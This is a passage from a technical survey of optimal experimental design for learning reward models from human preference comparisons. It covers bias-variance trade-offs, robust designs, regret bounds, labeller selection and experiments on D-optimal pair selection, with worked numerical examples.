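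| Average squared bias | 0.133 | 0.022 |
| Average squared error | 0.144 | 0.039 |

The variance-optimal design has six times the squared bias of the other design. For medium-length responses, its line is 0.5 too low on average, with a standard error of only 0.09, so a 95% confidence interval there almost never contains the true value. The G-optimal guarantee from Kiefer's theory still holds for variance, which is at most $2/120=0.017$ for any prediction. But the expected squared error for medium-length responses is 0.26, more than fifteen times that bound. Ten times as many ratings would reduce the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.134.

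The ratings also cannot show that the assumed model is wrong, a weakness Kirstine Smith had already seen in such designs. Draper and Pukelsheim (1996) make the same point in *An overview of design of experiments* about experiments with many factors. If each factor takes only two levels, the data cannot reveal any pure quadratic effect.

Placing all 120 ratings at the ends is best only if the curvature is very slight. Setting the derivative of the error to zero shows that $m=1$ is optimal within the interval when $|\beta|$ is at most $0.5\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, or about 0.05 here. With 1,200 ratings the limit falls to 0.014. More ratings reduce variance but not bias, so the variance-optimal design becomes harder to justify as the number of ratings grows.

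Box and Draper express the best compromise as the observations' root-mean-square distance from the centre, $\sqrt m$. The best distance is 0.58 if bias is the only error, 0.62 if bias and variance contribute equally, and still only 0.72 if variance contributes four times as much as bias. If variance were the only error, the best design would place the observations as far out as the experimenter can go, even beyond the region of interest. Box and Draper conclude that designers who had to ignore one of the two errors might do better to ignore variance.

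That conclusion depends on how large the bias typically is. Box and Draper assume that experimenters choose a model for which bias and variance errors are roughly equal, though they admit this is not very precise. A team with a thousand noisy labels and 4,096 features still has a lot of variance to worry about. The conflict over how widely to spread the points also weakens as the number of variables grows. For a plane fitted over a sphere in $k$ dimensions, the points in the design with the least bias have a root-mean-square distance from the center of $\sqrt{k/(k+2)}$ times the radius, which is 58% for one variable but 91% for ten.

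### Box's case against optimal design

In *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, Box (1999) repeats an objection from his 1982 paper on "alphabetic optimality", the design criteria named by letters such as D and G. To find an optimal design, a statistician asks the investigator for the important variables, the exact region of interest and the form of the relationship. According to Box, most investigators would answer, "I don't know these things but I hope to find them out".

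Box learned this at the chemical company ICI, where his suggestion in 1948 to use designed experiments met with derision. The company had already tried some very large ones, planned in full before the first run. After a few results, the chemists could see that they needed higher temperatures or had left out a variable, and they abandoned the plan. Box's alternative was to run a small experiment, fit a simple model, check it, and add observations where the check failed.

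His advice on robustness is to multiply the size of the departure from an assumption by the sensitivity of the result to that departure. In the length example, the departure is the same for both designs, but the sensitivity of the middle prediction to $\beta$ is 1 for the design with all ratings at the ends and 1/3 for the other. Designers cannot control how wrong their model is, but they can control this sensitivity through their choice of design.

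Box concedes that nobody can prove theorems about the process of investigation as a whole, because different investigators would take different paths through it, so his approach can't offer a guarantee for the whole process. He compares that process to a detective's work and the final test of a product to a trial, where strict rules of evidence apply. A team could reasonably do both by exploring freely to find a model and then testing it on new labels collected under a fixed plan.

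### Designs for a model that may be wrong

Decision theory can account for bias, and Kiefer published on optimal designs for biased models in the 1970s. In the length example, a team might assume only that $|\beta|$ is at most a limit $b$. The worst case is then $|\beta|=b$, and the minimax design minimises the error formula at that value. With $b=0.5$, the best second moment is 0.37, so the ratings are spread widely. With $b=0.05$, it is 0.95, and nearly all the ratings are again at the ends.

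In 1975, Peter Huber allowed far more kinds of departure from the assumed model. In his formulation, the true response is a straight line plus any function whose average square over the interval is at most $\eta^2$, and the designer minimises the largest average squared error over all such functions. Douglas Wiens later extended this approach to models with several variables. The set of allowed functions is a neighbourhood of the model, and its size determines the design. For 120 ratings with a noise standard deviation of 1, a neighbourhood with $\eta=0.15$ spreads the ratings nearly evenly, with about 30% more than average near the ends and 15% fewer near the middle. If $\eta=0.04$, the density is 2.8 times the average at the ends and a ninth of the average in the middle.

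The theorem does not determine $\eta$, and the data may not either, because a team that assumes a small departure collects few ratings in the middle, where it would have found a large one. Huber's neighbourhood also includes narrow spikes. A spike exactly at a tested setting can ruin the fit while adding almost nothing to the average squared departure, so the worst case is unbounded for every design with a finite number of settings. Since every real experiment has a finite number, designers have to approximate Huber's solution by spreading the observations out.

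Another approach is to list the models that might be true and look for a design that does reasonably well under each. *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination* (Pukelsheim and Rosenberger, 1993) considers an experimenter who expects a quadratic but wants to guard against a cubic. The table gives efficiencies for estimating the quadratic model and for estimating the cubic coefficient that would show the quadratic to be wrong.

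| Design between −1 and 1 | Quadratic model | Cubic coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One third at each of −1, 0 and 1 | 100% | 0% |
| One fifth at each of five equally spaced settings | 84% | 72% |
| 30% at each end, 20% at each of −0.32 and 0.32 | 94% | 50% |

The last design is the most efficient for the quadratic among those that keep at least 50% efficiency for the cubic coefficient. Giving up 6% of the efficiency is worthwhile to be able to detect a cubic at all. However, a quartic can equal zero at all four settings, so this design could not detect it. The five-setting design could detect a quartic, but is less efficient for the quadratic.

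The list of candidate models grows long when there are many variables. In *A Comparison of Three Approaches for Constructing Robust Experimental Designs*, Agboto, Li and Nachtsheim (2011) study an experiment with eight runs and five two-level factors. They allow for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, as when raters want long answers to some kinds of prompt and short answers to others. If one unknown pair of factors interacts, the standard design can estimate only 40% of the candidate models, while a design chosen for the whole list can estimate all of them. With two interactions, the best design they found could estimate only 82%.

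The Bayesian version puts every suspected term into one large model. DuMouchel and Jones, whose method Agboto and colleagues compare with others, divide the terms into primary ones, about which the designer claims no prior knowledge, and potential ones, which have a prior mean of zero and a variance of $\tau^2$. Draper and Guttman, in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, also treat the bias from omitted terms as random. The Bayesian approach requires much less computation than checking every model separately, but it can protect less well. With two interactions in the eight-run experiment, the DuMouchel-Jones design could estimate only 9% of the candidate models.

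The assumed size of the departure is now $\tau^2$, and the designer may never have thought about it. The documentation for the statistics program JMP (2026) gives a default prior variance of 1 for some optional terms and 1/16 for others. Suppose the team in the length example gives $\beta$ a prior variance of 1/16 and collects ratings only at −1, 0 and 1. With 120 ratings, the DuMouchel-Jones criterion puts about 33 at 0. With 12 ratings, it puts none there, so the design does not protect against the curvature the team included in its model.

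### Holding back observations to test the fit

The team can reserve some observations for detecting a departure from the assumed model, instead of assuming the departure's size. A lack-of-fit test compares how far the average scores fall from the fitted line with how much repeated ratings at the same setting vary. The test needs more settings than the model has parameters. *Practical Aspects for Designing Statistically Optimal Experiments* notes that neither of the two optimal designs it compares allows such a test.

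In the length example, the chance that a test at the 5% level detects the curvature depends on how many ratings the team puts in the middle. These figures are for a known noise variance.

| Ratings at −1, 0 and 1 | Chance of detecting $\beta=-0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 60, 0, 60 | No test possible |
| 54, 12, 54 | 38% |
| 30, 60, 30 | 78% |
| 20, 80, 20 | 73% |

The team would usually miss curvature large enough to invalidate the confidence intervals if it collected only 12 ratings in the middle. The design with 80 ratings there would usually reveal the curvature, and the team could then fit a quadratic to the same ratings, which would reduce that design's average squared error from 0.039 to 0.020.

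Data can pass the test even when the true relationship is not a straight line. If $\beta$ were −0.2, the 20-80-20 design would detect the curvature only 18% of the time. That curvature would do limited harm, since the line's bias would be smaller than its standard error at both the middle and the ends. A cubic term proportional to $x^3-x$ is a bigger problem because it is zero at all three settings, so the test cannot detect it however large it is. Box and Draper reject the design most sensitive to a quadratic departure, which has all but two observations at the centre, because it would lead to serious bias if the truth contained a cubic term.

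Preference data allow a similar test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The lopsided twelve-label design in the first section never compares A with C, so it cannot test this prediction. The even design compares them only four times, which is far too few. If A beat C only 73% of the time, the team would need about 120 labels on each of the three pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy. A failed test would show that the model is wrong, but not how labellers behave.

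### The largest error

Box and Draper average the error over a region, but someone who fears a single very wrong prediction wants a limit on the largest error. Maran and Szepesvari (2025), in *Beyond Least Squares*, study how misspecification affects this limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest maximum error that any member of the model family can achieve. Even with unlimited data, least squares may not find that member. Its maximum error can be as large as

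$$(1+\Lambda)\,\varepsilon .$$

The factor $\Lambda$ is the Lebesgue constant from approximation theory. It is the largest value that the fitted function can reach when the true function stays between −1 and 1, and it depends on the features and where the data are.

In the length example, the best possible line is off by at most 0.25. With all ratings at the ends, $\Lambda=1$, so the limit is 0.5, which is exactly the error in the middle. The 20-80-20 design does better on this quadratic curve, with an error of at most 0.33, but its guarantee against arbitrary departures is weaker. Its Lebesgue constant is 1.67, so for some other curves its error would be almost 2.7 times the smallest possible.

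For a G-optimal design with $d$ features, $\Lambda$ is at most $\sqrt d$, so with 4,096 features it could be anywhere from 1 to 64. Suppose some reward function in the family is within 0.05 of the truth everywhere, which is enough to change a 50% preference to only 51%. The theorem then guarantees that the fitted reward's error is at most 0.1 if $\Lambda=1$, but at most 3.25 if $\Lambda=64$. An error of 3.25 would be enough to change a 50% preference to 96%. The theorem covers least squares on numerical ratings, so it applies to logistic regression on comparisons only by analogy.

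The constant depends heavily on the type of feature. For data spread uniformly over an interval, *Beyond Least Squares* lists constants that grow in proportion to $d$ for polynomials and with the logarithm of $d$ for Fourier series, and that stay bounded for splines and wavelets. Maran and Szepesvari keep the constant bounded for polynomials on an interval by adding further features and choosing how strongly to damp each one. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, does not achieve this. A team can calculate $\Lambda$ for a finite list of inputs, but it must assume a value for $\varepsilon$ to get a limit on the error.

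An inaccurate reward model can still lead to a good choice. Banerjee and Gopalan, in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes its reward. They find conditions under which standard algorithms have an average regret that shrinks towards zero even though the reward model is badly misspecified. In the length example, any sloping line has its highest score at one end. If the true score is $1.2x-0.5x^2$, the longest responses are the best, and a policy that follows the line loses nothing. If it is $0.2x-0.5x^2$, the best length is slightly above medium, and the same policy loses 0.32 by choosing the longest responses. As long as the team fits a line, it cannot prevent that loss by changing where it places the ratings. A bandit algorithm would at least keep observing the true rewards of its choices, while a team that fixes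 its reward model before training receives no such correction.

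## Worst-case bounds for learning from comparisons

Scheid and colleagues study a team that fixes its reward model before training and so has to rely on labels it collected in advance. The team has a set of prompts with several responses each and a budget of $T$ comparisons, and it chooses every pair before it sees any labels. After fitting the reward model, it picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Its regret is the true reward it loses on the prompt where it does worst. Scheid and colleagues prove an upper bound on this regret for one design (a way of choosing the pairs) and a lower bound that holds for every design.

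They assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume that every feature vector and the true weight vector $\theta^*$ have length at most 1, so all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### Choosing the pairs

Ten thousand prompts with ten responses each already give 450,000 candidate pairs. A design assigns each pair a share $w_i$ of the labels, and Scheid and colleagues summarise it by the matrix

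$$M=\sum_i w_i\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

This leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, which the team cannot know yet. Without that factor, Kiefer and Wolfowitz's equivalence theorem applies exactly, so the largest standardised variance $x^\top M^{-1}x$ of any candidate pair is $d$ under the best design.

Scheid and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find such a design. At each step, it finds the pair with the largest standardised variance and moves some of the labels to it, choosing the amount that raises the determinant of $M$ the most. It stops once the largest variance is within a chosen tolerance of $d$. For the three responses A, B and C from the first section, $d$ is 2, and two steps from the lopsided design get close to the even one.

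| | A against B | B against C | A against C | Largest standardised variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 83% | 17% | 0% | 7.20 |
| After one step | 48% | 10% | 42% | 3.11 |
| After two steps | 36% | 33% | 31% | 2.08 |

The team then rounds each share up to a whole number of labels. An optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, so in principle rounding adds at most that many labels. But the published algorithm starts from equal shares for all pairs, and each Frank-Wolfe step increases one share and shrinks the others without ever making them zero. Rounding up exactly as published would therefore send every candidate pair to a labeller at least once. A practical version has to start from a small set of pairs or discard the tiny shares.

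### From an ellipsoid to a bound on regret

Once the labels arrive, the team fits $\hat\theta$ by regularised maximum likelihood and moves it back into the unit ball if it lies outside. Let $V=\lambda I+\sum_t x_tx_t^\top$, where the sum runs over all the labelled comparisons. Scheid and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V\le 20\left[\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+d\log\Big(\lambda^{1-1/d}+\frac{4T}{d\,\lambda^{1/d}}\Big)}+\sqrt\lambda\right].$$

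The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. The right-hand side sets its size and grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

To get from the ellipsoid to regret, take the prompt where the team does worst, and let $x$ be the features of the best response minus those of the response it picked. The picked response has the higher learned score, so $\hat\theta^\top x\le0$. The regret is therefore

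$$\theta^{*\top}x\ \le\ (\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top x\ \le\ \|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_V\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

The ellipsoid bounds the first factor by order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Because $x$ is the difference vector of a candidate pair, the equivalence theorem bounds the second factor, $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$, by $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)d/T}$ when the design is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The regret is therefore at most of order $d/\sqrt T$, again up to logarithms.

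The bound covers only the prompts and responses the team started with. A new response may differ from the others in a direction that no candidate pair contained, which can make $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ much larger.

### A bound of 87 on a quantity that cannot exceed 2

With a tolerance of 50% and $\lambda=1/d$, Scheid and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb E[\text{regret}]\ \le\ 30\,\frac{d+2}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{\log\frac{4T+1}{d^{\,1-1/d}}}+\frac{31}{\sqrt T}.$$

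With 1,000 features, the theorem applies only if there are at least a million comparisons, because it requires $T\ge d^2$. At a million, the fraction $(d+2)/\sqrt T$ is about 1, the square root of the logarithm is 2.88, and the bound on regret is about 87. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2 even if the team picks the worst response to every prompt. The bound is therefore vacuous until the team has roughly 3.7 billion comparisons, or about 68 billion with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B.

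The bound is large partly because its constants are loose. The 30 is a product of three factors. A factor of 10 comes from replacing $p(1-p)$ with its smallest possible value, about 0.1. A factor of 2 comes from moving the estimate into the unit ball, and a factor of 1.5 comes from the tolerance, although $\sqrt{1.5}$ would be enough. The proof also allows for twice as much noise as a yes-or-no label can have. Using $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the correct noise level lowers the bound from 87 to 35, and the break-even point from 3.7 billion comparisons to about 550 million, which is still far more than any team could buy from human labellers.

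Much of the rest comes from requiring the bound to hold in all 1,000 dimensions at once. For a single pair chosen in advance, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of at most about 0.10 with the same million labels. The reward model may therefore be quite accurate even when the theorem guarantees nothing, and a vacuous bound is not evidence for or against the model.

The bound also depends on the assumption about lengths. Two rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the better response wins at most 88% of comparisons. This excludes pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a correct answer and a string of random characters. Allowing 99% agreement requires weight vectors of length up to 2.3. $p(1-p)$ can then fall to 0.0099, so the factor of 10 becomes about 100. Even though the largest possible regret also rises from 2 to 4.6, the original bound would now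 be vacuous until about 86 billion comparisons.

### What a matching lower bound shows

Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. With at least 16 features and $T\ge d^2$, for every way of choosing pairs and every estimator there are some responses and some $\theta^*$ for which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{d\,e^{-5}}{4\sqrt T}.$$

The lower bound comes from a case in which all the true weights have the same size, $\sqrt{d/T}$, and only their signs are unknown. The responses are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, so the best response has the right sign in every coordinate. Reversing one sign changes the label probabilities so little that $T$ labels can't reliably determine it. With 1,000 features, every method gets at least 1.7 signs wrong on average for some $\theta^*$. When $T$ is a million, each wrong sign reduces the true reward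 by at least 0.001, so the lower bound on the average loss is about 0.0017.

The upper and lower bounds are both proportional to $d/\sqrt T$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a cleverer choice of pairs cannot change how the worst-case regret depends on the number of features and labels. A team that doubles the number of features should expect to need about four times as many labels for the same worst-case regret.

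Bounds with matching rates can still leave the size of the regret very uncertain. In the example, the upper bound is about 51,000 times the lower one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses a sharper inequality for how well a label can distinguish two reward functions, which raises the lower bound in the cube example to 0.034. The upper bound of 35 is still about 1,000 times as large. Because regret falls with the square root of the number of labels, this gap corresponds to a factor of a million in the number of labels needed.

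The match also does not show that an optimal design beats random pairs. In the cube example, random pairs of corners have a largest standardised variance of $2d$, compared with $d$ for the best design. Random selection therefore has the same rate and would need only about twice as many labels for the same precision.

### Rare features and late prompts

An optimal design helps most when a feature appears in very few of the candidate pairs. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, gives an example with lists of two answers that a labeller scores individually. All but one of the lists provide information about the same two features, and only the last list involves a third. If there are 1,000 lists and 2,000 queries, uniform sampling allocates about two queries to the last list, while the optimal design allocates 1,000.

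Whether that is a good use of half the budget depends on the rare feature. Two queries would be far too few if the feature separates safe medical advice from dangerous advice, but the thousand queries are wasted if it concerns a kind of prompt that users never send. The criterion weights all candidate pairs equally, although a designer could instead weight them by their effect on the policy.

Scheid and colleagues show what happens if the team cannot see all the prompts in advance and has to choose a pair of responses to each one before the next appears. Suppose that for the first $T-1$ prompts, the responses differ only in one feature, which turns out to have no effect on the reward. For the last prompt, they differ only in a second feature, which completely determines the reward. The first $T-1$ labels are then coin tosses, and only the last label is useful.

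In this example, that label is wrong 12% of the time, and following a wrong label gives a regret of 2, so the expected regret is about 0.24 whether $T$ is a hundred or a billion. No method can avoid this if an adversary chooses the order of the prompts. A team that had seen all the prompts beforehand would have put half its labels on the last prompt.

The result is relevant to kinds of request that nobody anticipated during labelling. More labels on the old kinds of prompt would not help with these, just as more labels did not help in the four-response example by Zhu and colleagues. The result does not apply to prompts drawn repeatedly from a stable distribution, because every common feature would appear early.

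### Rankings and the choice of labellers

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly study queries in which a labeller sees a list of $K$ answers and ranks all of them. They represent each list by a matrix $A_i$, whose columns are the difference vectors of all the pairs in the list, and extend the equivalence theorem to such matrices. If $V=\sum_i w_iA_iA_i^\top$, the design that maximises the determinant of $V$ also minimises

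$$\max_i\ \operatorname{tr}\big(A_i^\top V^{-1}A_i\big),$$

and the minimum is again $d$. Each column of $A_i$ contributes one variance, so this criterion limits the sum of the variances within a list.

For $n$ rankings, they bound the sum of squared errors over the pairs in any list by a constant times

$$\frac{K^6\,\big(d^2+d\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n}.$$

For fixed $K$, the error itself is again of order $d/\sqrt n$. The factor $K^6$ is suspicious, though, because it favors comparing two answers at a time over ranking more, even though a ranking of five answers orders ten pairs. Going from two answers to five multiplies the bound by 244. The sum then covers ten pairs instead of one, but the bound per pair is still 24 times larger. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the inequality they took from Zhu and colleagues may not be tight in $K$. They also have no matching lower bound, and they believe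 but do not prove that their method is near optimal.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the team choose who labels each pair. In their model, a labeller's consistency $\beta$ can vary by subject, and the labeller prefers the first response with probability $p=\sigma(\beta\,\theta^{*\top}x)$. Each label adds $xx^\top$ multiplied by $\beta^2p(1-p)$ to the information matrix. The table gives this multiplier for three labellers.

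| Consistency $\beta$ | Reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.88 | 0.17 |

The most consistent labeller is by far the best choice for a close pair but the worst of the three for a gap of 1. A labeller who picks the better response 99% of the time reveals which response is better but very little about how much better. Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent labeller is not always the most informative. Their theory assumes that each labeller's consistency is known and that all labellers share the same underlying reward, so it allows for noisy labels but not biased ones.

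Liu and colleagues also criticise the designs by Scheid and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues for leaving out $p(1-p)$. Their own method estimates this factor from the labels collected so far and chooses each new pair and labeller to maximise the determinant of the estimated information matrix. As the number of labels grows, the design becomes D-optimal for the true $\theta^*$.

This criticism is valid if the goal is the smallest confidence region, but less so if the goal is to bound the largest error. When response C was far below A and B, the even design, which Scheid and colleagues would choose, had a smaller worst error than the locally D-optimal design. The even design leaves out $p(1-p)$, so it doesn't neglect the lopsided pairs.

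Liu and colleagues prove that a policy's average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the policy maximises a cautious estimate of reward instead of the fitted one. The theorem has unspecified constants and applies only beyond an unspecified number of labels, so a team could not calculate whether the bound is vacuous for its label budget.

### Close calls and settled pairs

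Zhao and Jun object to D- and G-optimality as criteria because they depend on the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference, but not on where the interval lies. Suppose one pair of responses has an interval from 1 to 5 and another has an interval from −0.5 to 0.7. A G-optimal designer would collect more data on the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the first response in that pair is almost certainly better and the order of the second pair is still uncertain.

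Their goal is to order every pair correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, using as few labels as possible. If the team knew $\theta^*$, it would choose the shares that attain

$$\rho^*=\min_w\ \max_x\ \frac{x^\top H_w^{-1}x}{(\theta^{*\top}x)^2},$$

where $H_w$ is the information matrix with $p(1-p)$ included. The numerator is the variance from G-optimality. Dividing by the squared reward gap means that a pair needs high precision only if its responses are close in reward. The number $\rho^*$ depends on the particular responses and rewards, so a guarantee in terms of it is instance-dependent. An easy problem gets a smaller bound than a hard one.

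Since the team does not know $\theta^*$, the algorithm works in rounds. It first estimates $\theta^*$ from a G-optimal sample. In each later round, it recalculates the design, collects labels, and drops the pairs whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold that halves every round. When no pairs are left, it collects a second label for every comparison from these rounds and fits the final model only to the second labels. The confidence bound in the proof requires a design that does not depend on the labels in the final fit, so adapting the design roughly doubles the number of labels needed in the main phase.

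Zhao and Jun illustrate the gain with $d$ comparisons that each reveal one feature. The reward gap is 1 in all of them except the last, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A G-optimal method keeps cycling through all the comparisons until it has found which item in the last pair has the higher reward, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. A simpler greedy method stops labelling each pair once it has found the better item, so it needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$ labels. With 1,000 features and $\epsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal method needs 10 million labels and the greedy method needs 11,000.

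However, 10,000 of those 11,000 labels go to the one pair where a mistake would lower reward by 0.01. A team that cares about regret would not collect them. It could stop after measuring every gap to within about 0.1, and then a G-optimal design would not be wasteful. Zhao and Jun reply that regret is too coarse, because a model can have zero regret by finding the best response and still rank the second and third in the wrong order. Such errors matter for a reward model that scores many responses during training. It is much less clear that near-ties should get most of the labels, and with an exact tie the method would never finish.

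They also prove a lower bound for their problem. If no reward gap exceeds $B$, any reliable method needs at least $8p_B(1-p_B)\,\rho^*$ labels, up to a factor that depends on $\delta$, where $p_B=\sigma(B)$. For $B=2$ the multiplier on $\rho^*$ is 0.84, so $\rho^*$ describes the difficulty well. For $B=5$ it is only 0.05. The multiplier compares the lower bound with only the leading term of their upper bound, and the other terms can be enormous.

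The initial sample is one of them. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for its size requires more than six million labels at a failure probability of 5%. Zhao and Jun ran a practical version that starts with 75 labels. It separated more pairs from a tie than five other methods did, at about 10,000 labels and at 20,000, but the theorem does not cover this version.

The confidence bound in their proof comes from earlier work by Jun and colleagues. Unlike the ellipsoid, it has no extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in its width for a single pair. But it gives no guarantee until the design has reached a certain precision. With 1,000 features and rewards between −1 and 1, an optimal design may need up to about 1.1 billion labels to get there. At that point the bound limits the error on any one pair to about 0.03.

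### Making the gaps wider

Teams can also change how hard the comparisons are. A common method is to sample $N$ responses, have someone pick the best, and record it as the winner against another response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such data. In their simplest version, the losing response is an independent sample. If $F(y)$ is the share of responses that are no better than $y$, the fitted reward gap between two responses grows roughly as

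$$N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} .$$

With many possible responses, the fitted model gives a response at the 90th percentile about a 60% chance of being preferred to one at the 60th percentile when $N=2$, and a 94% chance when $N=8$. The higher probability makes their order easier to learn, but a large $N$ also leaves few comparisons between poor responses. Both responses fall below the median in one comparison out of 8 when $N=2$, and in one out of 512 when $N=8$.

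Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that a larger $N$ raises through the gap and lowers through connectivity, which is how well the training comparisons constrain the test comparisons. In their simulations, large $N$ was better with few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons $N=2$ was up to 10% more accurate than $N=8$. On prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels from a reward model, large $N$ was again better when data were scarce. As the data grew, small $N$ matched large $N$ but did not beat it. Because the bound has unspecified constants, a team could use it to decide whether to raise or lower $N$, but not to choose a value.

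### Experiments on D-optimal selection

Scheid and colleagues report no experiments, but other researchers have tested closely related designs. Mukherjee and colleagues used 2,000 questions with five answers each from the Nectar dataset, represented by 100 features. Their design needed 150 queries to reach the ranking accuracy that the closest competitor reached with 500. On 2,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, with 36 features, it needed 300 queries instead of 1,000. In both cases, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a ranking model to the real preferences and then simulated all the labels from it. The statistical model was therefore correct by construction, so the results show what the design can gain under ideal conditions.

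Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal selection on a reward model whose features change during training. The model was a small neural network whose input was a language model's representation of the prompt and response. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, used each of eight methods to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling, and then retrained the whole network. For the D-optimal method, they used the output of the last hidden layer as the features and estimated $p(1-p)$ with the previous round's model.

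Finding the best subset of about 20,000 pairs is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They calculate how quickly the determinant would change with each pair's weight and select the pairs with the largest values. This ranks pairs by $p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x$, which also appears in the equivalence theorem for logistic models. Because the method scores each pair separately, it can select many near-copies, as BALD can.

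Across three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, D-optimal selection and a variant that accounts for earlier labels ordered 500 responses to each test prompt more accurately than the other methods, picked better responses, and varied less between runs. One of the methods they beat maximises the determinant without $p(1-p)$, as Scheid and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues do. This result supports the criticism by Liu and colleagues, at least for average performance. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped, as did comparing responses to different prompts.

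Existing reward models, which Shen and colleagues call "golden", provided the labels in these experiments, and the same kind of model scored the results. The test therefore measured how quickly one reward model can imitate another. Human labellers disagree, and their choices may not follow any single score. Shen and colleagues also note that the method depends on informative features, and retraining the network changes the features for which the previous round's design was optimal.

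Zhao and Jun fitted a linear reward to frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter model, using the human labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They added 50 labels at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Their greedy method selects the pair whose confidence interval width exceeds its estimated gap by the most. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well at first but later improved more slowly. Selecting the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy method.

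The reward models also had to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged their choices. The greedy method did better than every alternative, but its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. These tests on human data did not include the algorithm with the instance-dependent guarantee.

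All three groups measured average performance, such as the share of pairs ranked correctly or the mean score of the selected responses. A G-optimal design limits the largest error, and it could do this without improving any average. It could also improve the averages and still leave one prompt with a very large error. Repeating the simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues would be a good way to check, because the true rewards are known there and the regret on the worst prompt can be measured directly.

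## Assumptions about labellers and what happens when they fail

Real labels, unlike simulated ones, come from people who disagree with each other, get tired or want a particular outcome, and increasingly from AI judges with their own biases. When the assumptions about labellers fail, maximum likelihood still produces an estimate and a confidence ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid may be centred on the wrong reward. A team can detect some of these failures by collecting the right extra labels, but others can't be detected from any number of labels.

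### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Suppose labellers prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, B to C in 60%, and C to A in 60%. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. A team that compares only A with B and B with C will fit its data perfectly, with A's reward 0.41 above B's and 0.81 above C's. The model then predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the team compares only B with C and C with A, B gets the highest reward. If it compares all three pairs equally often, the three rewards are equal. These results assume unlimited labels, so they differ only because of the team's choice of comparisons.

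*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves the general result. Let $\omega(y,y')$ be the true probability that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the reward that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y,y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\Big].$$

The divergence measures how far the model's win probability is from the true one, and the average weights each pair by its share of the data. The design therefore affects which reward the team estimates as well as how precisely, as it did with the straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Any error bound that still holds limits only the distance to this best-fitting reward, which may be a poor guide to what labellers prefer.

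A simulation in the same paper shows that a team could easily miss this if it checked only whether the learned reward settled down as data accumulated. The simulation used two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting reward, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached the best-fitting reward in both cases. The average error in predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong.

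Data can also fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The paper proves that the model holds whenever the winning and losing responses are independent draws, given the prompt, from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A team can arrange this by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. But if the strong model uses bullet points in 20% of its responses and the weak one in 5%, and they are otherwise alike, a response with bullet points gets a reward 1.56 higher than one without, whether or not anyone likes bullet points.

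The paper suggests treating a strong dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign, for example when an editor produces each winner by improving the loser. Dependence is hard to test for in responses as complex as text, and it does not prove the Bradley-Terry model wrong, since labellers could follow that model exactly on pairs of very similar responses. Checking all three pairs for consistency, as before, is more direct. Detecting the 60% cycle with 80% probability would take about 66 labels per pair. Few preference datasets have that many labels for any pair, so a team would have to collect them for this purpose.

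### Ratings that shift with the prompt

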